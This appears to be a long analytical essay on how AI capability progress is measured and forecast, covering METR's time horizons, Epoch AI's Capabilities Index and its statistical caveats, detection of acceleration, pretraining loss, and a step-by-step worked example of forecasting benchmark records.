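A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people were also new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knew the project.

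Ho and colleagues used the time horizon to check their own scale. They took the models with both measures, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the others. The R² was 0.85. The formula, in minutes, is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, against measured values of about 4 and 137. METR's tasks were not part of the ECI at its launch, according to a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so the two measures had different inputs. But any two measures that rise with each generation of models will correlate. GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, reached an R² of 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The joined scale's 0.85 is better than most single benchmarks achieved,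 but less impressive than it would be for two measures without a common trend.

Measuring a long horizon requires long tasks, and models have repeatedly caught up with METR's. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

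METR published a further update in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure".

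The human times are a large source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Counting failed human attempts instead raises the horizons by 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A horizon of ten hours is therefore only a rough estimate, even when the trend is fairly stable.

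Human time also works as a unit only where it predicts how hard a task is for AI. It predicts this well for METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed had little to do with whether models succeeded.

### Single questions or average scores

Ho and colleagues' equation comes from item response theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Item response models normally use the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues use each benchmark's average score because only the average is published for many benchmarks.

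Average scores can hide progress. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 4, all with a slope of 3. A model with a capability of 1 scores 48%, and a far better model with a capability of 3 scores 52%, because both solve nearly all the easy questions and very few of the hard ones. The results on individual questions show the difference more clearly, because the better model solves about 5% of the hard questions and the other solves practically none.

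Epoch AI built its combined maths index from individual questions. They come from two competition-style tests, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, and from FrontierMath, with additional results from a site called MathArena. The chance that a model solves a question is

σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its slope. This is the same curve as before, except that every question has its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving a question of median difficulty the values a = 1 and b = 0. It then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

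The time horizon also uses results on individual tasks. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as an application of item response theory in which the time people need for a task stands in for its difficulty.

### One number for many skills

Critics of a single capability score object that models are good at different things. Ho and colleagues found this in their own prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, where a model has to recognise places from images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI score and still be excellent at its speciality.

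One remedy is to calculate a separate score for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only one field's benchmarks, such as those for maths. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160 does as well at maths as expected of a model with a general score of 160. But these scores can't show whether AI is improving faster at maths than at programming, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

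Another remedy is to estimate several abilities instead of one. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while the reverse is true of many models, so no single scale can rank both people and models correctly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Together, these scales predicted scores withheld from the fitting much better than a single scale did.

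However, the available scores can barely support the four scales, though a single number is a crude summary. Four scales need far more data than one, and only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of skills. The Policy Lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

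### Which benchmarks count, and how often

A benchmark's weight in the joined scale depends partly on whether its creators published it as one benchmark or several. Suppose a model's scores on two equally informative benchmarks imply capabilities of 2 and 3, for a combined estimate of 2.5. If the second benchmark had been published as two halves, the estimate would be about 2.67, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using question-level results. An analyst who lacks these can give each half less weight.

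The choice of benchmarks matters even more. Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The ECI excludes benchmarks that use Elo ratings because it requires scores between 0 and 1. Developers may also report only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards.

Ho and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by dropping benchmarks at random 100 times, and the yearly gain in capability hardly changed. They also compared benchmarks that leading developers report with ones those developers don't report. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

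These checks are reassuring about single benchmarks but not about the whole collection. If nearly all the benchmarks have short answers that a computer can check, a random subset will too. A shift over time in what the benchmarks test would also be hard to detect. As benchmark creators add more tests of programming and long reasoning, models that are good at these tasks will rise on the scale, partly because the scale has changed.

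### Are equal steps equal gains?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The data can't establish this, because the spacing of the scores depends on the shape of the curve that the analyst chose. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60% if the straight line is used, but three times as large a gain if the S-curve is used.

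It is even possible to change the spacing without affecting the fit at all. If e^C and e^D replace C and D, the equation becomes

score = 1/(1 + (e^D/e^C)^α)

and every predicted score is exactly the same as before. The table shows three OpenAI models on the original scale, on this exponential scale, and in minutes according to Ho and colleagues' formula for the time horizon.

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Second gain divided by first |
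|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability C | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.65 | 1.1 |
| e^C | 5.0 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 1.9 |
| Converted to minutes | 3.8 | 23 | 181 | 8.2 |

The two gains are almost equal on the ECI, but in minutes the second gain is eight times as large as the first. A straight line on a chart of the ECI can therefore show the same progress as a line that curves steeply upwards on a chart of time horizons.

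Minutes at least have a real zero, but we can't tell from them which gains are equal. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities in place of time horizons, and after rescaling, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability labelled in minutes than to a chart of time horizons in the strict sense.

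On any given benchmark, equal steps on the S-curve scale multiply the predicted odds by the same factor. But this applies only to benchmark scores, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. Claims about order and timing are safer. If one developer's model reaches a level that a rival reached eight months earlier, stretching the scale doesn't change the eight-month gap.

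### What the joined scale and the pooled model can each answer

Joining benchmarks produces an only modestly longer series. The ECI has 23 frontier records, compared with at most 14 on any single benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data. The larger benefit is that the joined series covers a much wider range of capability than any single test could.

| Question | Pooled record model | Joined scale |
|---|---|---|
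| How large will the next record on a benchmark be? | A median and a wide range | No answer without a forecast of the next model's capability |
| How often is an improvement ten times the usual size? | About one time in fifty | No direct answer |
| How do two models with no shared benchmark compare? | No answer | An estimate, if other models connect them |
| What would a model score on a test it hasn't taken? | No answer | A prediction from the benchmark's curve |
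| Can it cover benchmarks with almost no models in common? | Yes | No |

For example, the curves predict that a model with an ECI of 155 would score 68% on WeirdML and 88% on ARC-AGI. The pooled model can't make these predictions because it doesn't include which system set each record. But it can cover hundreds of older vision and language benchmarks, where researchers often built a separate system for each task and few systems had scores on several.

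The joined scale may also explain why some benchmarks in the pooled model have larger improvements than others. If a new record-holder is 5 ECI points better than the last, the predicted improvement is 0.40 log-odds on WeirdML and 1.05 on ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. Some of the variation that Erdil and Sevilla found between benchmarks may therefore come from how widely the questions vary in difficulty, rather than from faster progress on some tasks.

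## How can a change of pace be detected from a dozen points?

Even the joined series is short. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fits one straight line to 13 records by reasoning models and a second to 10 records by models without reasoning. The first line rises by 14 points a year on the Capabilities Index and the second by 6.

The lines differ in height as well as slope. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models were released, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the slower rate. A single jump like this is easy to mistake for a lasting change of pace when there are only a few points on either side.

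The two series also overlap. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, with seven exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The last five non-reasoning records came after reasoning models had scored higher, so only 18 of the 23 records were the best score by any model at the time.

### What one record can do to a slope

Because Epoch AI publishes the scores, anyone can refit the lines with one record missing.

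| Records in the fit | Points a year |
|---|---|
| All 10 non-reasoning records | 6.4 |
| Without GPT-4.5, the last | 5.8 |
| Without GPT-4, the first | 10.8 |
| All 13 reasoning records | 14.2 |
| Without GPT-5.5 Pro (the lowest result) | 13.8 |
| Without o1 (the highest result) | 14.6 |

No single record has much effect on the slope for reasoning models, but GPT-4 strongly affects the slope for non-reasoning models. It came out 352 days before the next record, and points far from the rest have the most effect on a fitted line. Without GPT-4, reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of 2.2 times.

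Removing a model can also turn other results into records. If the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had no score, the series would start with the June version, at 121.9, and would also include an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. The slope would then be 9.5 points a year and the ratio 1.5.

Keeping GPT-4 in is as defensible as leaving it out, because no model beat it for almost a year, which is evidence of slow progress. But "6 points a year" poorly describes a long standstill followed by a climb. The nine later records typically lie within half a point of their own line, while the line through all ten typically misses by two points. Reasoning models probably did improve faster, but how much faster depends largely on whether the fit includes GPT-4, a single model from 2023.

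### The forecast, and the scores that followed

Epoch AI also gives a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model on each date. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take 500 bootstrap versions of the index, each estimated from a random resample of the data.
2. In each version, fit a new line to the frontier models.
3. Around each line, allow for the scatter of single models, using a distribution with wider tails than a bell curve because the line rests on so few points.
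4. Average the 500 distributions and take the 5th and 95th percentiles.

For 3 December 2026, the line is at 168.8 and the interval runs from 165.2 to 175.0. An ordinary regression that treats the 13 scores as exact would give an interval about half as wide, from 166.3 to 171.4. Uncertainty in the index scores is therefore a large part of the total. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis but is slightly behind it in the September data.

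The interval applies only if a new record is set on that date, so it doesn't forecast when the next one will come. The September data run to mid-August and include no model that beats Claude Fable 5, which set the record of 162.5 on 9 June. Claude Opus 5 came closest, with 161.6 in late July. By 13 August the line had reached 164.5, which is two points above the record, or about seven weeks of progress.

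That is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a standing record always falls behind a rising line until somebody beats it. When Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September, the record had stood for 84 days, and an earlier record had lasted 104. The data end before GPT-6.2 Astra and the other autumn models, so we can't use them to test the forecast for December.

A single new model would also be weak evidence of a change of pace. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one data point has a minimal effect on the best estimate of a trend. His example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that seemed far ahead of the trend in spring 2026. The same holds for the September records. If the next record came on 3 December at the top of the interval, six points above the line, the slope would rise only from 14.2 to 15.7.

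### Testing eight curves on four metrics

Epoch AI's April 2026 study examined whether progress had sped up. It used four metrics: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the combined maths index and an index based on WeirdML V2. For each metric, Epoch AI compared eight curves, where t is time and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
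|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break chosen from the data | A new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
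| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A pace that rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

A curve with more parameters can fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. In expanding-window validation, the analyst fits a curve to the early data, forecasts what comes next, adds one observation and repeats. For example, a line through the first five reasoning records, up to June 2025, forecasts 150.5, 152.9 and 154.6 for the three records of the following six months. The actual scores were 150.0, 150.3 and 153.1, so the root mean squared error was 1.8 points. Forecasting no change would have given an error of 3.9 points.

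Epoch AI measured errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month horizon as the main test in advance, which made it harder to pick one that favoured a particular curve. The first windows ended between January 2024 and January 2025, depending on the metric.

The study also prepared four versions of each dataset. One contained only records, another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, and the other two turned the records into daily values. Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations by dropping each observation in turn or, for daily data, each continuous block of 10% of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI calls this an approximate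 technique, not a formal test.

The reasoning split did best on three metrics, where it gave reasoning models a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each of these metrics. The data therefore favour a faster pace but don't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising, and these two possibilities lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

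The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, when the first window for the Capabilities Index ended, couldn't have drawn a line for reasoning models because there weren't any. The split describes what happened well, but nobody could have used it to predict the change.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it had so little data from before the reasoning models. Another possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that developers' recent training hasn't focused on conditions as restricted as this benchmark's, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

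### Frequent releases can look like faster progress

Daily values are useful because a change in the release schedule can look like acceleration. Suppose the best model inside AI labs improves by one point a month. For two years, developers release it once a year, with scores of 0 and 12. From the start of the third year, they release it every month, with scores of 24, 25, 26 and so on.

| | Average record, carried forward | Average record, interpolated |
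|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 17.5 |
| Year 3 | 29.5 | 29.5 |

If each record stands until the next release, the yearly average rises by 12 points and then by 17.5. This looks like a speed-up of 46%, although only the release schedule changed. With daily interpolation, which draws a straight line from each record to the next, the average rises by 12 points both times.

Periods with frequent releases also get more weight when each release counts once, both in fitting a curve and in measuring its errors. Epoch AI therefore calculated errors per release and per day, and its main conclusions held in both cases.

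The same correction barely changes the September result. Lines fitted to daily interpolated values rise by 13.9 points a year for reasoning models and 5.7 for the others. The release schedule therefore doesn't explain the difference. However, interpolation doesn't reduce GPT-4's influence on the non-reasoning line, because almost half of the days in that series fall between GPT-4 and the next record.

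Interpolation makes it difficult to monitor progress as it happens, because the value for a given day can't be calculated until the next record arrives. Hundreds of daily values also contain no more information than the dozen records behind them, so Epoch AI dropped whole blocks of days in its stability check.

### An alarm that often goes off by mistake

Ho and colleagues tried to detect acceleration automatically. Their method fits two line segments to the capabilities of frontier models and sets the date of the break automatically. They count the break as an acceleration if the second slope is more than twice the first.

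The method was tested on simulated models whose progress suddenly sped up while benchmark difficulty kept rising steadily. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

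But the method also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. Suppose that progress is speeding up in 20 of 100 periods and the method detects every case. At the 38% rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so three in five alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that deserve a closer look.

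On real data, the method put a break in April 2024 and found that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards (0.689 units a year, up from 0.352). This falls just short of the paper's threshold. The usual explanation for the speed-up is the arrival of reasoning models, but the first of these came out five months after the estimated break. With so few records around the break, the date could easily be off by five months.

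Letting the software choose the date of the change could plausibly cause false alarms. The table shows the 13 reasoning records split in different places, with the record at each split counted on both sides.

| Record at the split | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 15.6 | 14.6 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.0 | 16.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.7 | 18.3 | 1.4 |
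| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 12.6 | 17.4 | 1.4 |

An analyst who picked o3 as the break point would report a slight slowdown, and one who picked GPT-5 Pro would report a speed-up of more than 40%. GPT-5 Pro lies further below the overall line than any other record, so splitting the records there lowers the end of the first segment and the start of the second. A search for the largest break will tend to find such points, whether or not the pace has changed.

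### Whose progress does the frontier measure?

A line fitted only to record-setting models follows whichever company is ahead, and OpenAI set ten of the 13 reasoning records. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that has continued since, argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

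Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But ending the second period at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, would lower its rate to 16 points a year. With even fewer points for a single company, one model can again strongly affect how large the acceleration looks.

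People have read the later break as a sign that AI is speeding up its own development. METR studied that break in Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was late to the large-scale training on reasoning that had sped up OpenAI a year earlier. If so, each company sped up once, and the two breaks should not be added together.

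The shape of Anthropic's break is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Todd thinks an unusually large increase in training compute could explain Mythos, in which case Anthropic may not be able to repeat the gain.

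When a trend line is fitted only to record-setters, a company can speed up for a year without affecting it, as long as the company remains behind. The named releases in Epoch AI's April study, or a separate series for each developer, can help detect such changes.

### Is agreement between metrics independent evidence?

The April study's results were consistent across three metrics, and earlier work found similar breaks. Epoch AI's earlier analysis dated a 90% acceleration of the Capabilities Index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizon to October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite another estimate for the time horizon, in which the doubling time fell from seven months to four, a speed-up of 75%.

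The agreement would be strong evidence if the metrics were independent. If each had a 38% chance of a false alarm, as in Ho and colleagues' simulations, all three would give false alarms together only 5% of the time. But if the metrics always rose and fell together, the chance of three false alarms would still be 38%, and the second and third metrics would add no evidence.

The metrics are partly independent. They use different questions and units, so a faulty answer key or a badly chosen scale on one shouldn't affect the others. But they score many of the same models, and the Capabilities Index and the maths index share a benchmark, FrontierMath. Benchmark creators also design new tests around what current models can almost do, which could bend the trends on several metrics in the same direction.

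Two measurements that seem to disagree can come from the same data. Todd reports that Mythos was on trend on Epoch AI's index but made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version. A commenter pointed out that both results came from Anthropic's data, because Epoch AI had no official score and the first figure was converted from the second. The results differed because they used different scales and comparison models.

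The time horizon may also distort the apparent pace of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so steadily improving models would pass through that range unusually fast. This could explain part of an apparent speed-up in 2024, but it can't easily explain a fast pace that continued once horizons had reached several hours. ErnestScribbler describes another possible bias, which nobody outside METR can yet test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than it seems.

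The more serious objection is that all the metrics leave out tasks that need human judgement. Epoch AI notes that the three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have targeted these fields, and automatic checking makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Agreement between such metrics is good evidence that progress on checkable tasks sped up, but it is little evidence about tasks that need human judgement, even if many more coding and maths benchmarks show the same acceleration.

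### Pretraining loss, a measure without records

A measure that doesn't come from benchmarks can avoid these shared weaknesses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses how well 13 OpenAI models predict text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI had tested every model on the same held-out sample of its own code, so the analysis needed no stitching and could use every model, whether or not it set a record.

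The unit is log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of such probabilities over every token (a word or part of a word) in the sample. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and one of 90% contributes 0.11, so a lower log-perplexity is better.

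The line that Cotra and colleagues fitted falls by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The ratio of the slopes is uncertain because the earlier slope is so close to zero that a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. METR puts the ratio at between four and ten, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

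When progress appears to speed up depends on whether it is measured by loss or by benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, OpenAI's models gained 27 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. In 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor the one METR introduced in Kinniment and colleagues' update showed a matching acceleration.

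This is partly because loss doesn't reflect the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. An analyst who tracked only loss would have missed the rise of reasoning models.

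This doesn't explain why the faster fall in loss hasn't shown up in the indices. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, and OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between them. This is only a hypothesis, which METR published as a preliminary note.

The loss data also have problems, and Mowshowitz lists several. The held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer is the software that divides text into tokens. If a passage has a total loss of 500 and the new tokenizer divides it into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the average loss per token rises from 0.50 to 0.56 even though the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change like this would hide progress in 2024 and exaggerate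 the later acceleration.

Anthropic has since published its own curve. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change of pace is less clear, partly because its earlier progress was steadier than OpenAI's. The companies measured loss on different text, so their values can't go on one chart.

OpenAI's break may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then, around March 2026, released a model that combined the delayed improvements. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep the line steep. The steep part of the line covers less than ten months, which is too short to show which explanation is correct.

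## How would one carry out such an analysis, step by step?

This example uses three benchmarks with different metrics. Assault is an Atari game scored in points. OSWorld-Verified measures the percentage of tasks on a computer desktop that an AI system completes. CIFAR-10 measures how many of 10,000 small photographs a system assigns to the correct one of ten classes. All three have dated results, so the analysis can use real numbers.

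### Choose a question and a source

The main question here is how large the next improvement will be on each benchmark. A second question is whether the pace has changed.

*AI Progress Measurement* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), an archive compiled for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists results for Assault and CIFAR-10, including those that did not set records. It covers little after mid-2017, so later records are missing. *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (Yutori, 2026) copies the official OSWorld-Verified results up to 7 August 2026.

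SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, has a long series of records, but it isn't necessarily a better choice because the series mixes better models, better scaffolds and luck. The 107 submissions in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) include about 27 records, almost twice as many as any benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data. Ten of the 26 improvements between records are five tasks or fewer out of 500. Each submission also combines a model with a scaffold, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for the same model differed by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds. It also compared each of the top 30 submissions with the next one down and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant.

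### Decide which results are comparable

In Atari research, some tests begin with a random number of idle moves and others begin from a position in a human expert's game. Excluding the human-start results leaves 12 of the 20 scores for the game Assault. Otherwise, a human-start score of 10,951 from December 2015 would have counted as a record. The three earliest records are not labelled by type of start, so one can only assume that they are comparable.

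One of the remaining records involved no new algorithm. An algorithm called DQN scored 3,359 ± 775 in February 2015, and a later paper reported 4,280 for the same algorithm. The 4,280 record stays in the series for now, but it is an obvious candidate for removal.

For some games, no rule gives a clean series. On Montezuma's Revenge, *Go-Explore* (2019) lists 3,705 as the best earlier score and reports its own scores as 43,763, 666,474 and a best of 18 million. The improvement, as a log ratio, is 2.5 if the analyst uses the lowest of these scores and 8.5 if the analyst uses the highest. Go-Explore also trained partly without the randomness that many competing methods had to handle.

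Scores on OSWorld-Verified depend heavily on the number of steps allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The series includes only models tested with 100 steps and without extra coding tools. It starts on 28 July 2025, when the maintainers repaired faulty tasks. On the XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, they asked users to compare new runs only with the updated results. The series can't include OSWorld 2.0 results, since Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes that version as a separate, harder benchmark.

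A change in the test setup can make earlier and later scores incomparable, even when the questions stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation re-tested key models and now shows only the newer runs by default.

The analysis also needs a rule for dating results, and the series here use the dates in the two sources throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5's full name contains the date 29 September 2025, but its OSWorld result is dated 31 October. If that result were moved to the earlier date, two others, 45.0% and 53.1%, would no longer be records. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found a SWE-bench Verified entry dated before the benchmark existed.

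### Build the series and convert the scores

One would sort the comparable results by date and mark the records. If several results share a date, only the best can be a record. The others stay in the file. CIFAR-10 has ten records among 56 results, and OSWorld-Verified has ten among 32.

For Assault, the gain is the log ratio after subtracting 222.4 points from each score, which is the score for random play in the *Agent57* table. The last gain is ln((11,477 − 222.4)/(9,011.6 − 222.4)), or 0.25. For the other two benchmarks, the gain is the difference in log-odds.

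| Record index | Assault, points | Gain | OSWorld-Verified, % | Gain | CIFAR-10, % | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 537 (14 Jul 2012) | – | 41.4 (28 Jul 2025) | – | 80.00 (1 Jul 2011) | – |
| 2 | 628 (19 Jul 2012) | 0.25 | 41.8 (16 Sep 2025) | 0.02 | 88.79 (16 Jun 2012) | 0.68 |
| 3 | 3,359 (26 Feb 2015) | 2.05 | 45.0 (1 Oct 2025) | 0.13 | 90.50 (3 Dec 2012) | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4,280 (22 Sep 2015) | 0.26 | 53.1 (14 Oct 2025) | 0.32 | 90.68 (16 Jun 2013) | 0.02 |
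| 5 | 5,393 (20 Nov 2015) | 0.24 | 62.9 (31 Oct 2025) | 0.40 | 91.20 (14 Apr 2014) | 0.06 |
| 6 | 7,672 (6 Jan 2016) | 0.37 | 63.3 (31 Jan 2026) | 0.02 | 91.78 (1 Jul 2014) | 0.07 |
| 7 | 9,012 (24 Feb 2016) | 0.17 | 72.1 (8 Mar 2026) | 0.40 | 93.72 (22 Sep 2014) | 0.29 |
| 8 | 11,477 (5 Apr 2016) | 0.25 | 80.4 (20 Apr 2026) | 0.46 | 95.59 (15 Feb 2015) | 0.37 |
| 9 | | | 80.7 (9 Jul 2026) | 0.02 | 96.53 (28 Feb 2015) | 0.25 |
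| 10 | | | 86.0 (1 Aug 2026) | 0.38 | 97.11 (10 Feb 2018) | 0.19 |

### Plot the gains by record index and by date

None of the three series shows a clear decline when plotted against the record index. Fitting a power law to each gives slopes of −0.44 for Assault (standard error 0.50), +0.70 for OSWorld-Verified (0.75) and −0.13 for CIFAR-10 (0.55). All three slopes are compatible both with no decline and with the −0.573 that Erdil and Sevilla estimated from 254 benchmarks. Seven or nine improvements are too few to measure this slope.

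Very small gains strongly affect the OSWorld slope. Three of the gains are only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, while two runs of the model that scored 80.4% had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If a record has to beat the last one by at least a full point, the gains are 0.15, 0.32, 0.40, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.40, which look more like growth than decline.

The plots by date look different. Assault's record stood for 952 days and then rose six times in little more than a year. On CIFAR-10, eight waits between records lasted from 13 to 351 days each, and the next lasted 1,078 days. A forecaster who used the median of those eight waits, 158 days, would have expected the last record in August 2015, two and a half years too early.

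### Forecast the next improvement

The last gain on CIFAR-10 serves as an example. A forecaster in 2015 knew the first eight gains, which add up to 1.94, and could have made five forecasts:

1. **No improvement.** The record stays at 96.53%.
2. **The last improvement again.** A gain of 0.25 gives 97.28%.
3. **The average improvement.** 1.94/8 is 0.24, which gives 97.26%.
4. **A separate power law.** The line fitted to the eight gains is −1.60 − 0.20 ln t. At t = 9 it gives −2.04, a gain of 0.13, and a record of 96.94%.
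5. **A pooled forecast.** Erdil and Sevilla's average curve gives −1.545 − 0.573 ln 9 = −2.80. CIFAR-10's earlier gains were above that curve by 0.44 on average, and eight gains get a weight of 58%, so the forecast is −2.80 + 0.58 × 0.44 = −2.55. That is a gain of 0.08 and a record of 96.78%.

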